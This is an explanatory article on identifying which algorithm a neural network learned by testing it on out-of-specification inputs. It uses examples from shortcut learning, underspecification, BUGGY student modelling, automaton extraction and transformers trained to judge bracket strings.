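# Using Out-of-Specification Inputs to Identify Which Algorithm a Neural Network Learned

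## Why correct answers do not show which algorithm produced them

Testing a neural network on out-of-specification inputs is a way to find out which algorithm it has learned. Several algorithms can give the same correct answer to every input the network normally receives, so even a perfect score does not show which one the network uses. A tester therefore lists the algorithms that could explain the network's answers so far, looks for inputs outside the normal range on which those algorithms give different answers, and runs the network on them.

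A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a list of numbers, into an output through a long chain of arithmetic. A training program sets the adjustable numbers, called weights, that the arithmetic depends on. It starts from random weights, runs the network on many examples, compares the outputs with the right ones, and repeatedly adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. Large networks have billions of weights, and *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) notes that networks of this kind can approximate any continuous function, so their design alone does little to determine what they compute. In older, symbolic AI, programmers wrote the rules themselves. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) points out that a language model's algorithms instead come from training and have no obvious location inside the network where an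 engineer could read them.

A network's specification is the set of inputs that its makers trained it on or said it could handle, together with the correct output for each. Any other input is out-of-specification. Inputs drawn from the same source as the training data are in-distribution.

Suppose someone trains a network to return the largest number in a list, and every training list is in ascending order, such as [2, 5, 7] or [1, 4, 4, 9]. The network reaches perfect accuracy. It may have learned to compare the numbers and keep the largest, or it may just as well have learned to copy the last item, which is simpler and also correct on every such list. The list [7, 2, 5] distinguishes the two rules, because the first returns 7 and the second returns 5.

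If the network answers 5, it is not returning the maximum. If it answers 7, it is not copying the last item, but that does not yet prove that it finds the maximum, because other rules also fit the ascending lists and also give 7 here. One of them is "return the larger of the first and last items":

| List | Maximum | Last item | Larger of first and last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 5, 7 (like the training data) | 7 | 7 | 7 |
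| 7, 2, 5 | 7 | 5 | 7 |
| 2, 7, 5 | 7 | 5 | 5 |

This kind of test can only eliminate rules that somebody has thought of, so much depends on how the tester chooses the inputs.

### Functions and algorithms

A mathematical function pairs inputs with outputs, and an algorithm is a series of steps that produces the pairing. *Towards a Definition of an Algorithm* (Yanofsky, 2010) also distinguishes programs from algorithms. Two students who each write code for mergesort (split the list in half, sort the halves, merge them) produce two programs for one algorithm. Quicksort (pick an item, put smaller ones before it and larger ones after it, repeat on each side) is a different algorithm, but it computes the same function as mergesort because both give the same output for any list of numbers, such as 2, 5, 7 for the input 7, 2, 5.

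Algorithms that compute the same function can require vastly different amounts of computation. *A metric on programs computing the same function* (Doubrovinski, 2025) uses the example of the minimum spanning tree problem, which is like finding the cheapest set of roads that connects every town on a map. An efficient method and a brute-force search through all the possibilities return identical results. Doubrovinski concludes that matching inputs and outputs is far too coarse a test of whether two algorithms are the same.

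The neuroscientist David Marr built this distinction into a general scheme for studying brains and machines. Marr and Poggio (1976), in *From Understanding Computation to Understanding Neural Circuitry*, listed four levels of description, and by 1982 Marr had settled on three: the computational level (what problem the system solves), the algorithmic level (what representations and steps it uses) and the implementation level (how physical parts carry out those steps). His example in *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology* (1976) was the Fourier transform, which a digital computer performs with one algorithm and a laser with photographic plates performs with a very different one. A network's test score is evidence about the computational level, and only for the inputs in the test, while the question of which algorithm the network learned belongs to the algorithmic level.

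Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich (2008) argue in *When are two algorithms the same?* that no precise criterion captures what people mean by "the same algorithm". They consider Euclid's method for finding the greatest common divisor of two positive whole numbers, which can use either subtraction or division. For 21 and 6, the subtraction version goes from 21 to 15, 9 and 3, then from 6 to 3, and stops because the two numbers are equal. The division version gets from 21 to the remainder 3 in a single step. Whether these are two algorithms or one is debatable. On a very simple machine that writes numbers as tally marks, the difference disappears because the natural way to divide is to subtract repeatedly. Asking which algorithm a network learned therefore makes most sense relative to a list of candidates, each written out at a stated level of detail. A candidate algorithm is an explicit procedure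 that would explain the network's in-distribution answers.

### Candidates that some input separates, and candidates that none does

Write *S* for the inputs in the specification, and *A*(*x*) and *B*(*x*) for the answers of two candidates to an input *x*. Both candidates explain a network with perfect in-distribution answers if *A*(*x*) = *B*(*x*) for every *x* in *S*. Outside *S* there are two possibilities:

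- For some *x*, *A*(*x*) ≠ *B*(*x*). Such an *x* is a distinguishing input, and the network's answer to it counts against at least one of the candidates. "Return the maximum" and "return the last item" are a pair of this kind.
- *A*(*x*) = *B*(*x*) for every input whatever. Mergesort and quicksort on lists of numbers are such a pair. No quantity of answers can favour one over the other, and evidence has to come from inside the network, from the intermediate quantities that it computes.

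It is not always obvious whether two algorithms compute the same function, and Yanofsky notes that no general procedure can determine this for arbitrary programs. A single input on which two candidates give different outputs proves that they differ, but even a long search can miss such an input. Sometimes a proof settles the question, as it does for the standard sorting methods.

Whether a test can distinguish two algorithms also depends on which inputs the tester allows. The division and subtraction versions of Euclid's method always give the same answer for positive whole numbers, but they can behave differently when given zero, which is outside their specification. Given 6 and 0, the division version divides 0 by 6, gets no remainder, and returns 6, while the subtraction version subtracts 0 from 6, still has 6 and 0, and never reaches an answer.

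Looking inside a network does not necessarily resolve the ambiguity. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical program that translates English into Spanish, with training text in which every doctor is male and every male person is a doctor. Inspecting the program reveals a neuron (one unit of the network) that is active whenever the program chooses the masculine article. The neuron may respond to the person's profession or to their sex, and only the first would indicate a bias. The two readings coincide on the training text, just as "maximum" and "last item" coincide on ascending lists. Distinguishing them requires a different kind of sentence, such as one about a man who is not a doctor.

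### Why held-out test data cannot help

Developers normally split the collected data at random, train the network on one portion and measure its accuracy on the other, called the held-out data. This detects a network that has merely memorised its training examples, but not one that has learned a wrong rule that happens to work throughout the collection, because both portions come from the same source. In the example of the lists, every held-out list is also in ascending order, so testing on more of them would not reveal a rule that fails on other lists.

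A few unsorted lists would hardly help show which algorithm the network learned. If one list in a thousand were out of order, a network that copied the last item would still score at least 99.9 percent, and a developer would probably attribute any errors to noise.

A held-out score supports a claim about average performance on future inputs from the same source. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes this claim as a kind of contract. It is enough for many purposes, but it doesn't cover other kinds of inputs, and the candidate algorithms differ only on those.

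### Kinds of out-of-specification input

Testers use several kinds of out-of-specification input. A corrupted input is an ordinary one that the tester has partly damaged, for instance by changing a carried 1 to a 0 halfway through a written-out addition. An out-of-range input is well formed but too large or too long, such as two twenty-digit numbers given to a network trained on sums of five-digit numbers. A malformed input breaks the rules of the format, as "3 + × 4" does. An adversarial input is computed to cause an error. In the standard example, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy altered the pixels of a panda photograph by amounts too small to see, and the network then labelled it a gibbon. The kinds overlap, since an adversarial photograph is also a corrupted one.

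Malformed inputs can help identify a network's algorithm, even though they often have no right answer. Each candidate algorithm must give a definite output, and the outputs must differ. For "3 + × 4", a procedure that keeps the last operator returns 12 and one that keeps the first returns 7. Neither answer is correct, but either would be evidence about which procedure the network uses. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) sets a stricter requirement for a good test outside the training distribution, because its aim is to measure whether a network generalises as people want. The test must have a well-defined intended solution, which rules out white noise.

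A network's answer to an out-of-range input may match none of the candidate algorithms. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) describes two behaviours far from the training data. Networks that output an unbounded number, and that lack the normalisation layers which keep internal values within limits, tend to continue in a straight line from the edge of the data. Kang and colleagues, whose work the paper discusses, found that networks with high-dimensional inputs instead drift towards a constant, close to the best single guess for the whole training set. Suppose a network trained on the squares of numbers between 0 and 10 is asked for the square of 20. The correct answer is 400, a straight line continued from the edge gives about 300, and the average training answer is about 33. Either wrong answer would show that the network does not compute squares in general, but a tester who had listed only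 "square the number" and some rival formula could easily misread it.

### Shortcut learning and underspecification

Machine-learning researchers have known since about 1980 that a finite set of examples cannot by itself determine a rule. Something else must determine which rule is chosen, and they called it "bias". Two papers from 2020 gave the problem its current names in deep learning.

Geirhos and colleagues define shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard test data but fail under other conditions. A shortcut is thus a heuristic, a simple rule that is right on many inputs but does not solve the task in general. They trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars always appear at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network could solve this task in at least three ways: by shape,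 by location, or by counting white pixels (the moons are smaller). Held-out pictures follow the same pattern, so all three rules classify them correctly. When the researchers moved the shapes to other positions, the network's accuracy fell to chance, which showed that it had learned the location rule. Varying the size of the shapes would have ruled out pixel counting in the same way.

The same paper argues that people miss shortcuts partly because they assume that a machine that performs like a human also works like one. It calls this the "same strategy assumption." In Marr's terms, people infer the algorithm from success at the computation.

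Later that year, D'Amour and colleagues studied how training selects among rules that score equally well. They call a training pipeline (the model design, data and training method together) underspecified if it could return many different predictors with about the same held-out performance. Earlier work had treated related ideas under names such as "Rashomon sets" and "predictive multiplicity". One of their examples uses a standard epidemic model instead of a neural network. In this model, early infections grow at a rate of β − 1/*D*, where β is the transmission rate and *D* is the average number of days a person stays infectious. Early case counts reveal only that difference, so a β of 0.5 with a *D* of 5 fits them as well as a β of 0.4 with a *D* of 10, because both give 0.3. The fitted curves match at the start and then diverge, and in one pair that the researchers plot, the predicted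 peaks differ by orders of magnitude. The values of β and *D* that the fitting procedure returns depend on the value of *D* at which it starts.

The same thing happens at full scale. The team trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The copies differed only in their random seed, which sets a network's starting weights or the order of its training data. On ordinary held-out photographs, their accuracy averaged 75.9 percent, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions, the average was 19.7 percent and the standard deviation 2.4 points, and a copy's accuracy on ordinary photographs did little to predict its accuracy on pixelated ones. Even on ordinary photographs, where the copies were nearly equally accurate, two copies gave different labels about 16 percent of the time.

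D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from an older and better-known problem, in which the wrong rule scores best on the training data. Some classifiers of skin lesions, for example, learned to rely on the ink marks that surgeons draw around suspicious spots. The marks help predict the diagnosis in the training pictures, so a network that ignored them would score worse, and every retrained copy should show the same defect. When the problem is underspecified, as it is for the network trained on ascending lists, the right rule scores as well as its rivals, and chance determines whether training arrives at it.

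The spread among the 50 copies shows that they compute different functions on pixelated pictures, but not which function each one computes, since many different rules could produce a score of 22 percent there. Identifying the rule a network uses requires writing down the candidate rules first. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (Li, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) starts this way. Its networks sort strings of brackets into valid and invalid, and every training string is either properly nested or has unequal numbers of opening and closing brackets. Checking the nesting and comparing the two counts therefore give the same answer on every training string. They give different answers on ")(", which has equal counts but is not properly nested.

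## Choosing inputs on which the candidate algorithms disagree

A person can work out in their head that ")(" distinguishes a nesting rule from a counting rule. With more candidates or longer inputs, it is safer to let a computer find such cases. The procedure has six steps:

1. Write each candidate as a program. A description such as "checks the nesting" leaves gaps, for instance about what the rule returns for an empty string.
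2. Run the programs on many possible inputs and keep those on which their outputs differ. If the inputs are short, the computer can try all of them.
3. Check that the network can read those inputs at all.
4. Record what each candidate predicts, before anyone sees the network's answers.
5. Run the network.
6. Compare its answers with the predictions.

The third step is easy to neglect. A network accepts only the symbols in its fixed vocabulary, and the software around it may shorten a long input or remove unexpected characters first. Many transformers (the type of network behind most language models) add a learned list of numbers to each symbol to mark its position. If no training string was longer than 20 symbols, the numbers for later positions still have their random starting values, and a wrong answer to a 30-symbol string may result only from those untrained values.

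### Three rules for judging brackets

Suppose a network labels bracket strings true or false. In its training data, every true string is properly nested, such as "(())". Every false string starts with a closing bracket and has unequal numbers of opening and closing brackets, such as ")()". At least three rules fit these data: true if the numbers are equal, true if the nesting is proper, and true if the first bracket is an opening one.

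There are sixteen strings of four brackets. The three rules agree on seven of them, all of which resemble the training data, and disagree on the other nine. Two of the nine are enough to identify the rule:

| String | Equal numbers | Proper nesting | First symbol opens |
|---|---|---|---|
| ))(( | true | false | false |
|)( | true | false | true |

No single string could separate all three candidates, because one true-or-false answer divides them into at most two groups. With both strings, two true answers point to the equal-numbers rule, two false answers to the nesting rule, and false then true to the first-symbol rule. True then false matches none of these rules, so a network that gave those answers would have made an error or would be following a rule that is not on the list.

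The two strings in a pair need to separate all three rules together. The pair "))((" and ")()(" does not, because the nesting rule and the first-symbol rule both return false for each string, while the third rule returns true.

### Allowing for errors

A trained network seldom follows a rule perfectly. Suppose it gives the opposite of its rule's answer 5 percent of the time. The probability that it answers true to "))((" is then 0.95 under the equal-numbers rule and 0.05 under the nesting rule, so a true answer multiplies the odds of equal numbers against nesting by 0.95/0.05 = 19. If the errors are independent, a true answer to "())(" multiplies the odds by 19 again, for a combined factor of 361.

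The odds of the equal-numbers rule against the first-symbol rule rise only by a factor of 19, because both rules predict true for "())(". If the three rules were equally likely initially, then after two true answers the probabilities are about 95 percent for the equal-numbers rule, 5 percent for the first-symbol rule and 0.3 percent for the nesting rule.

However, errors are often not independent. Most networks give the same output for the same input unless someone deliberately adds randomness, so repeating a string gives the tester no new information. Similar strings can also trigger the same fault. For example, both strings in the table contain "))" and end with "(", so a network that handles either feature badly may make errors on both.

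Suppose that when the network departs from its rule on one string, it has an even chance of departing from it on the other. It then departs on both strings 2.5 percent of the time and on neither 92.5 percent of the time. Two true answers multiply the odds of equal numbers against nesting by 0.925/0.025 = 37, about a tenth of the earlier figure. If the errors always coincide, the second string adds nothing and the factor stays at 19. Varying the length and arrangement of the test strings helps, and a thousand near-copies of one string should not count as a thousand pieces of evidence.

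### Picking the next input

When many inputs distinguish the candidates, the general rule is to pick the one with the highest expected information gain. This is the amount by which the answer should reduce the tester's uncertainty, on average. If candidate *i* has probability *pᵢ*, the uncertainty in bits is the entropy

*H* = −Σ *pᵢ* log₂ *pᵢ*

which is 0 when one candidate is certain and 1 when two are equally likely. The expected gain from an input *x* is

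gain(*x*) = *H* (now) − Σ *P*(*y* | *x*) × *H* (after seeing *y*)

where the sum runs over the possible outputs *y*, and *P*(*y* | *x*) is the probability of *y* averaged over the candidates.

Three equally likely bracket rules amount to 1.58 bits of uncertainty. Only one of them returns true for "))((", so a network that makes no errors answers true with probability 1/3, which identifies the rule, and false with probability 2/3, which leaves two equally likely rules and 1 bit of uncertainty. The expected remaining uncertainty is 0.67 bits, so the expected information gain is 0.92 bits. With 5 percent errors, the gain falls to 0.65 bits. Testing "(())" provides no information because all three rules return true.

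The best inputs divide the probability as evenly as possible. With eight equally likely candidates and an error-free network, a string that separates four candidates from the other four yields one bit of information, while a string that separates one from the other seven yields 0.54 bits. After each answer, the tester updates the probabilities and applies the formula again. The formula measures uncertainty only among the listed candidates, so an input scores no higher for being able to expose a rule nobody has listed.

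### Where the method comes from

In *Conformance Testing*, Lee and Yannakakis trace the theory to a 1956 paper by Edward Moore on "gedanken-experiments", or thought experiments. Moore considered a machine with a finite number of internal states. Each input symbol produces an output and moves the machine to a new state, and the experimenter sees only the inputs and outputs. Two states are different if some sequence of inputs, called a separating sequence, produces different outputs from them. In one of Lee and Yannakakis's examples, a three-state machine that receives the input "ab" outputs 01, 11 or 00 depending on where it started, so that input reveals the starting state.

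Not every machine has such a sequence, and for some the shortest one is exponentially long. Adaptive tests, which choose each symbol based on the previous outputs, avoid this exponential length. Lee and Yannakakis explain that whenever an adaptive test can identify the starting state, an efficient method can find one of manageable length. Other machines are hard to test by any method. For example, a machine that works like a combination lock, giving an unusual output only after six particular digits, may require a million attempts.

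In the 1970s, John Seely Brown and Richard Burton applied the same idea to schoolchildren. *Aspects of a Theory for Automated Student Modelling* (Brown, Burton and colleagues, 1977) represents a child's mistaken method as a correct arithmetic procedure with one or more faulty parts, or "bugs". Each bug is a piece of program that a computer can run. Whenever a column added up to ten or more, one boy wrote down the digit he should have carried and left out the units digit. His teacher thought that his errors were random. When he answered 3191 to a word problem that required 2975 + 1828, the teacher concluded that he had trouble with word problems too.

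Brown and Burton's team built a game called BUGGY, in which a computer plays a student with a hidden bug and teachers set it problems to find out what the bug is. One group of teachers first saw 17 + 5 = 13. They tried 18 + 6 and 43 + 79, and decided that the student was adding the carried digit to the units digit within each column. That rule fitted everything they had seen, but so did a simpler one, adding up all the digits in the problem:

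| Problem | Carry plus units in each column | Sum of all digits |
|---|---|---|
| 17 + 5 | 13 | 13 |
| 18 + 6 | 15 | 15 |
| 43 + 79 | 23 | 23 |
| 21 + 39 | 51 | 15 |
| 51 + 1707 | 1758 | 21 |

BUGGY then tested the group on 21 + 39, which the student had answered with 15, and later gave 21 as the answer to 51 + 1707. Brown and colleagues remark that the teachers' own problems were too similar to the first example. The researchers had also written a routine that worked out which bugs were still possible and chose problems to distinguish between them. They dropped it because it was too slow and a simpler generator, which produced a broad range of problems, worked surprisingly well.

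VanLehn, in *Acquiring Procedural Skills From Lesson Sequences*, credits Brown and Burton's 1978 study with finding a surprisingly large variety of bugs. Brown and VanLehn (1980), in *Repair Theory*, require a bug to reproduce a child's answers to an entire test, including the exact digits of the wrong ones. They treat errors that fit no procedure as "slips", like the 5 percent of departures in the bracket example.

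*Controversial stimuli* (Golan et al., 2019) applies the method to modern neural networks, but with the networks as the candidates and human vision as the unknown. A computer adjusts an image until two networks classify it differently, for example one as a 3 and the other as a 7. People then say what they see, and each answer counts against at least one of the networks. The designers do not need to know the correct label in advance. An ordinary adversarial image is less useful because it may fool both networks in the same way. A tester who can write a candidate as a formula may be able to compute suitable inputs directly from it.

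### Searching for counterexamples automatically

The teachers and vision researchers started with existing candidates. In *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017) used a program to propose the candidates as well. They studied recurrent networks, which read a string one symbol at a time, update a list of internal numbers after each symbol, and finally accept or reject the string. Their candidates were finite automata, machines like Moore's in which each state means "accept" or "reject".

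The program relies on L\*, an algorithm that Dana Angluin published in 1987. L\* needs answers to two kinds of question. The first is whether the network accepts a given string, which the program finds out by running the network. From these answers L\* constructs an automaton. The second question is whether that automaton agrees with the network on every possible string and, if not, where they differ. Answering this exactly is probably infeasible, so Weiss and colleagues use an approximation:

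1. The program groups the network's internal states into regions and treats each region as one state, which produces a second, rougher automaton.
2. It compares the two automata and looks for a string on which they disagree. At least one of them must be wrong about the network there.
3. It runs the network on that string. If the L\* automaton is wrong, the string is a counterexample and L\* constructs a new automaton. If the rougher one is wrong, the program divides a region in two and repeats the comparison.
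4. It stops when the two automata agree or when time runs out.

The researchers tried this on two networks trained to recognize whether the brackets in a string of letters and brackets were balanced. Both classified all of the about 44,600 training strings correctly. No finite automaton can check nesting to unlimited depth, because it would need more states for every extra level. Each automaton that L\* proposed was correct up to a certain depth, and each counterexample led to an automaton that was correct one level deeper. Within 400 seconds the search reached depth 8 for both networks, whereas a search that tried random strings reached only depths 2 and 3. The first search also found an unbalanced string that one of the networks accepted.

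The network trained to recognize e-mail addresses scored 100 percent on 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings, but the search soon found that it accepted "25.net" and "5x.nem", neither of which contains an @. Random sampling found no new counterexample in 400 seconds.

These counterexamples are reliable because the program has run the network on each one, but agreement between the two automata does not prove that either matches the network. In one run on a different task, the program accepted a two-state automaton that matched the network poorly. The method also works poorly on a network that follows no compact rule. For the e-mail network, it produced a 134-state automaton that did little better than chance at reproducing the network's outputs on the training strings.

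### Inputs on which a whole class of methods must fail

A mathematical proof can sometimes replace the list of individual rival algorithms. In *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen*, Gray (2026) built a test on which interpolation (predicting a new case from its similarity to training examples) fails. The task uses a row of cells, each 0 or 1, that all update together in steps. A cell becomes 1 if it and its two neighbours contain an odd number of 1s, and otherwise becomes 0. Gray trained small transformers to predict several steps ahead, but ignored the network's error wherever one chosen pattern, out of the eight possible three-cell patterns, occurred. The network therefore never received the correct output for that pattern.

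Suppose the hidden pattern is 111, whose correct output is 1. Changing any one cell gives 011, 101 or 110, which all have the output 0, so a method that copies the nearest examples is wrong. Taking the majority output of all seven visible patterns also gives 0, because four of them have the output 0 and three have the output 1. Gray proves that nearest-neighbour methods, several kinds of statistical smoothing, and standard decision trees all fail in this way whichever pattern is hidden. In the experiments, they scored 0 percent on the hidden pattern.

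The transformers had one other source of information, because a wrong value for a hidden cell causes errors in visible cells at the next step, and training did penalise those errors. Gray checked with an equation solver that two steps of data always determine the missing output, while one step never does.

After 50 passes through the training data, only 8 of 80 runs recovered the hidden entry, and average accuracy on it was 10.6 percent. Gray then used 220 passes for the patterns that had failed, and 47 of 60 runs succeeded, with an average accuracy of 71.5 percent. A random forest (a large collection of decision trees) given the same multi-step data scored below half a percent.

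Success on this test rules out every method that the proofs cover. It is weak evidence about which other rule the network uses, because the hidden entry can take only two values and a network that settled on one at random would be right half the time. Gray therefore fitted a formula to the behaviour of two fully successful networks and found the interactions between cells that the odd-number rule requires.

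A second experiment makes success by luck less likely. Its networks were trained to identify which two operations linked a set of whole numbers, with one of the 49 possible pairs of operations omitted from each network's training. On the four omitted pairs that Gray analysed closely, average accuracy ranged from 28 to 73 percent, while no interpolating baseline exceeded 18.2 percent. However, there is no proof that interpolation must fail in this case.

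### When the true algorithm is not on the list

Elimination can leave one candidate even when the network uses none of them. In the bracket example, the rule "true if the first symbol opens and the last one closes" also fits all the training data. Like the nesting rule, it returns false for both "))((" and "())(". The string "(()" separates the two rules, because the first-and-last rule returns true while the nesting rule returns false, since one opening bracket is never closed.

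Lee and Yannakakis note that for any test sequence, it is easy to construct a machine that passes but differs from the intended one. Engineers usually assume a limit on the number of states the machine can have. *Intrinsic Properties of Complete Test Suites* (2015) gives an example in which the two input sequences 0000 and 100 expose every faulty machine with up to two states, but a faulty machine with four states passes both. According to *New Fault Domains for Conformance Testing of Finite State Machines* (2024), there is typically no sensible way to set a small limit for a machine whose interior is hidden, because each additional yes-or-no variable can double the number of states. Such a limit is even harder to justify for a neural network, whose internal state is a long list of numbers.

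As a simple precaution, the tester can add a catch-all candidate, "some other rule", that answers true or false with equal probability. Suppose the network answers true to "))((" and false to "())(", a combination that none of the three rules predicts. Without the catch-all, equal numbers and nesting each end at about 49 percent, although each failed on one of the strings. If the catch-all starts with the same probability as the other candidates, it ends at 72 percent, a sign that the tester should look for new candidates. The catch-all also reduces confidence in a rule that fits. If the network answers true to both strings, equal numbers ends at 75 percent instead of 95, because the catch-all would produce those answers a quarter of the time. It is only a rough substitute for an unlisted rule, however, since a real one may agree with a listed rule on almost every string.

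Another option is to train many networks with different seeds, run them (and optionally the candidate programs) on a large and varied set of unusual inputs, and group them by how often their answers agree. If some networks agree closely with one another but with none of the programs, they probably share a rule that is not among the candidates, and the inputs on which their answers differ from the others' are a good place to look for it. If the networks rarely agree with one another, they may have no common rule on those inputs.

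New candidates can also come from unexplained errors. Brown and VanLehn ran thousands of children's tests through their diagnostic programs and searched by hand for new bugs in the errors the programs couldn't explain, until few new ones appeared. Feldman, Cho and colleagues (2018) point out in *Automatic Diagnosis of Students’ Misconceptions in K-8 Mathematics* that lists written by hand still miss misconceptions nobody has seen before. Their system works backwards from a student's answers to find a faulty combination of basic skills that would produce those answers.

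Control inputs guard against a different mistake, reading a network's general confusion as evidence for a rule. A control is as unusual as the test inputs, but all the candidates give the same answer to it. For the network trained on ascending lists, [5, 2, 7] is a control because the list is out of order, but the maximum, the last item and the larger of the first and last items are all 7. If the network answers 2, it is following none of those rules, and its answer to [7, 2, 5] is little evidence for any of them.

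Controls also give a more realistic error rate than held-out data. If a true-or-false network gets 30 percent of its controls wrong, a distinguishing string multiplies the odds by about 0.7/0.3 = 2.3 instead of 19. In the bracket example, every string on which the three rules agree resembles the training data, so the controls have to be unusual in some other way, such as length.

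## Brackets and sentences: networks that learn different rules from the same data

Li and colleagues trained 270 small transformers to label strings of brackets true or false. The networks all saw the same training strings and learned to label similar strings almost perfectly. On a kind of string missing from the training set, 66 networks labelled every string true, three labelled every string false, and the rest labelled some true and some false.

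The experiment compares two candidate rules. Write *n* for the length of a string, and *o*(*j*) and *c*(*j*) for the numbers of opening and closing brackets among its first *j* symbols. The rules are:

- Equal count: true if *o*(*n*) = *c*(*n*).
- Nesting: true if *o*(*n*) = *c*(*n*) and also *o*(*j*) ≥ *c*(*j*) for every *j* from 1 to *n*.

The difference *d*(*j*) = *o*(*j*) − *c*(*j*) is the depth at position *j*. In the string "())(", the depths are 1, 0, −1 and 0. The final depth is 0, so the equal-count rule accepts the string. The nesting rule rejects it because a depth of −1 means that a closing bracket has no earlier opening bracket to match.

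The training set has 200,000 different strings of up to 40 brackets, with lengths clustered around 20. Half are properly nested and labeled "true". The other half are random strings with unequal numbers of opening and closing brackets, labeled "false", so both rules fit the whole set. The rule "true if the first bracket opens" does not fit the set, because about half of the false strings also start with an opening bracket.

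The 1,000 test strings all have equal counts but wrong nesting, so only the equal-count rule accepts them. A network's score is the percentage of test strings it labels false, so a score of 0 fits the equal-count rule and a score of 100 fits the nesting rule.

### What the 270 networks learned

The networks had one, two or three layers, which are successive rounds of processing. Each layer had two or four attention heads, the components that determine which earlier symbols the network draws information from. The researchers set weight decay, which shrinks the weights towards zero during training, to 0, 0.001 or 0.01. For each of the 18 combinations, they trained 15 networks, using five sets of starting weights and three orderings of the training data. Every network correctly labelled at least 99 percent of held-out strings from the training distribution.

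Li and colleagues then mapped the networks, placing those with similar outputs for the test strings close together, and found three clusters. Networks in one cluster scored near 0, as the equal-count rule predicts, and those in another scored high, closer to what nesting predicts. The third contained 12 networks that all scored about 55 percent and gave nearly identical answers. These networks labelled a test string true if its first bracket was an opening one and false otherwise.

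The 55 percent figure comes from how the test set is made. Of all the 20-bracket strings with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, half start with a closing bracket and one in eleven is properly nested. The test set excludes the nested strings, which all start with an opening bracket, so the share that starts with a closing bracket rises to 0.5/(10/11), or 55 percent.

The number of layers had a large effect on which rule a network followed:

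| Layers | Networks | Scored exactly 0 | Scored 90 percent or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 61 | 0 |
| 2 | 90 | 0 | 15 |
| 3 | 90 | 5 | 13 |

Two-layer networks most often scored around 90 percent, and only 2 percent of them scored below 20 percent. Three-layer networks had scores across almost the whole range.

A hand-built network helps explain why one layer may be too few for nesting. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025), a collection of recipes for constructing transformers, describes a two-layer transformer that checks nesting. In the first layer, an attention head at each position averages all the symbols so far, counting an opening bracket as +1 and a closing one as −1. This average is negative exactly when the depth is negative. The second layer then checks whether the average is negative at any position in the string. The recipe doesn't prove that a single layer cannot check nesting,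 but it is consistent with the result that none of the one-layer networks learned it.

Weight decay made networks with the same number of layers behave more alike. It pushed one-layer and three-layer networks towards equal count and two-layer networks towards nesting. If weight decay favours simple rules, as researchers often say, then which of these two rules is simpler depends on the network implementing it.

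The number of heads per layer made no significant difference, but changing the seed for only the starting weights, or only the order of the training data, often moved a network's score by 10 points or more, and in the most extreme cases by over 90. A tester who finds that one network checks nesting therefore cannot assume that a retrained copy will too.

### A rule that appears only on unfamiliar strings

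The 12 networks in the third cluster must use the first-symbol rule on the test strings and some other method on in-distribution strings. The first-symbol rule would mislabel half of the false in-distribution strings, making it only 75 percent accurate overall, but these networks were at least 99 percent accurate.

Li and colleagues suggest that the first-symbol rule is left over from early training. Checking the first bracket is an easy way to get three-quarters of the training strings right, so a network may first develop a circuit (a group of components that work together) for doing this. Later it develops a better method and learns to suppress the old circuit on the kinds of string in the training data. Those don't include strings with equal counts and wrong nesting, so training doesn't teach the network to suppress the old circuit on them. The researchers call this remnant a vestigial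 circuit.

Their first piece of evidence is that all 12 networks had one layer and no weight decay. Weight decay tends to remove parts of a network that no longer help, and every one-layer network trained with it ended at a score of 0. The second is that most one-layer networks seem to have gone through a first-symbol phase during training, when their scores were close to 55 percent. The researchers saved copies of each network at five points in training. When a saved one-layer copy scored between 54 and 56 percent, its answers almost always matched the first-symbol rule.

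Two-layer and three-layer networks also passed through scores of about 55 percent, but their saved copies were not following the first bracket. The score alone could not identify the rule, and the difference showed only in the answers to individual strings.

This evidence is circumstantial because it does not isolate the circuit itself. If the hypothesis is right, however, these 12 networks answer unusual inputs using a rule that they do not use on ordinary ones. In that case, we can't assume that a network's answers to unusual inputs reveal the rule behind its ordinary answers, which limits what such a test can verify.

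The mismatch was detectable because the first-symbol rule fails on ordinary strings. A leftover rule that also fitted ordinary strings would be much harder to notice. For example, a network might count brackets on ordinary strings but use an older nesting check when the counts are equal and the order is wrong. It would give the same answers as a network that always checks the nesting.

### Attention heads that track depth

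Li and colleagues also looked for signs of the nesting rule inside the networks, using only in-distribution strings. Each network produces its label at a marker at the end of the string, where each attention head gives some brackets more weight than others. The researchers counted a head as hierarchical if these weights separated the brackets at negative depth from the rest on at least 80 percent of the strings that contained both kinds.

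Nearly all the hierarchical heads were one of two types. A negative-depth detector always gives more weight to the brackets at negative depth. A sign-matching head gives more weight to those brackets only if the string ends at a negative depth, and otherwise gives more weight to the brackets at zero or above. On "()))", where the depths are 1, 0, −1 and −2, both types give more weight to the last two brackets. On "())(", which ends at depth 0, the detector gives more weight to the third bracket and the sign-matching head gives more weight to the other three.

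Hierarchical heads never appeared in the first layer, so the one-layer networks had none. Deeper networks in which at least one head behaved hierarchically on ordinary strings were more likely to reject the test strings. Of the networks with hierarchical heads, 81 percent had only the sign-matching type, 9 percent had only detectors and 8 percent had both.

To measure how well the heads predict the rule, the researchers calculated the probability that a prediction method ranks a randomly chosen nesting network above a randomly chosen network of another kind. Guessing gives 0.5. They compared the heads with a method that knew only the number of layers, the number of heads and the weight decay:

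| Information used | Familiar settings | New combination of layers and weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical heads on ordinary strings | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Training settings alone | 0.95 | 0.54 |

Familiar settings predicted the rule better than the heads did. New combinations of settings were almost useless for predicting it, while the heads still carried some information. A figure of 0.73 is well above chance but too low to say confidently which rule a single network learned.

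Such a correlation does not show that the heads carry out the nesting check. Li and colleagues tested this with ablation, which means disabling or flattening a component to see how the output changes. They forced every head to draw equally on all earlier symbols. Scores fell in networks with detectors, as they should if the detectors help to find nesting errors, but rose in networks with sign-matching heads, which rejected more of the test strings without their learned attention patterns.

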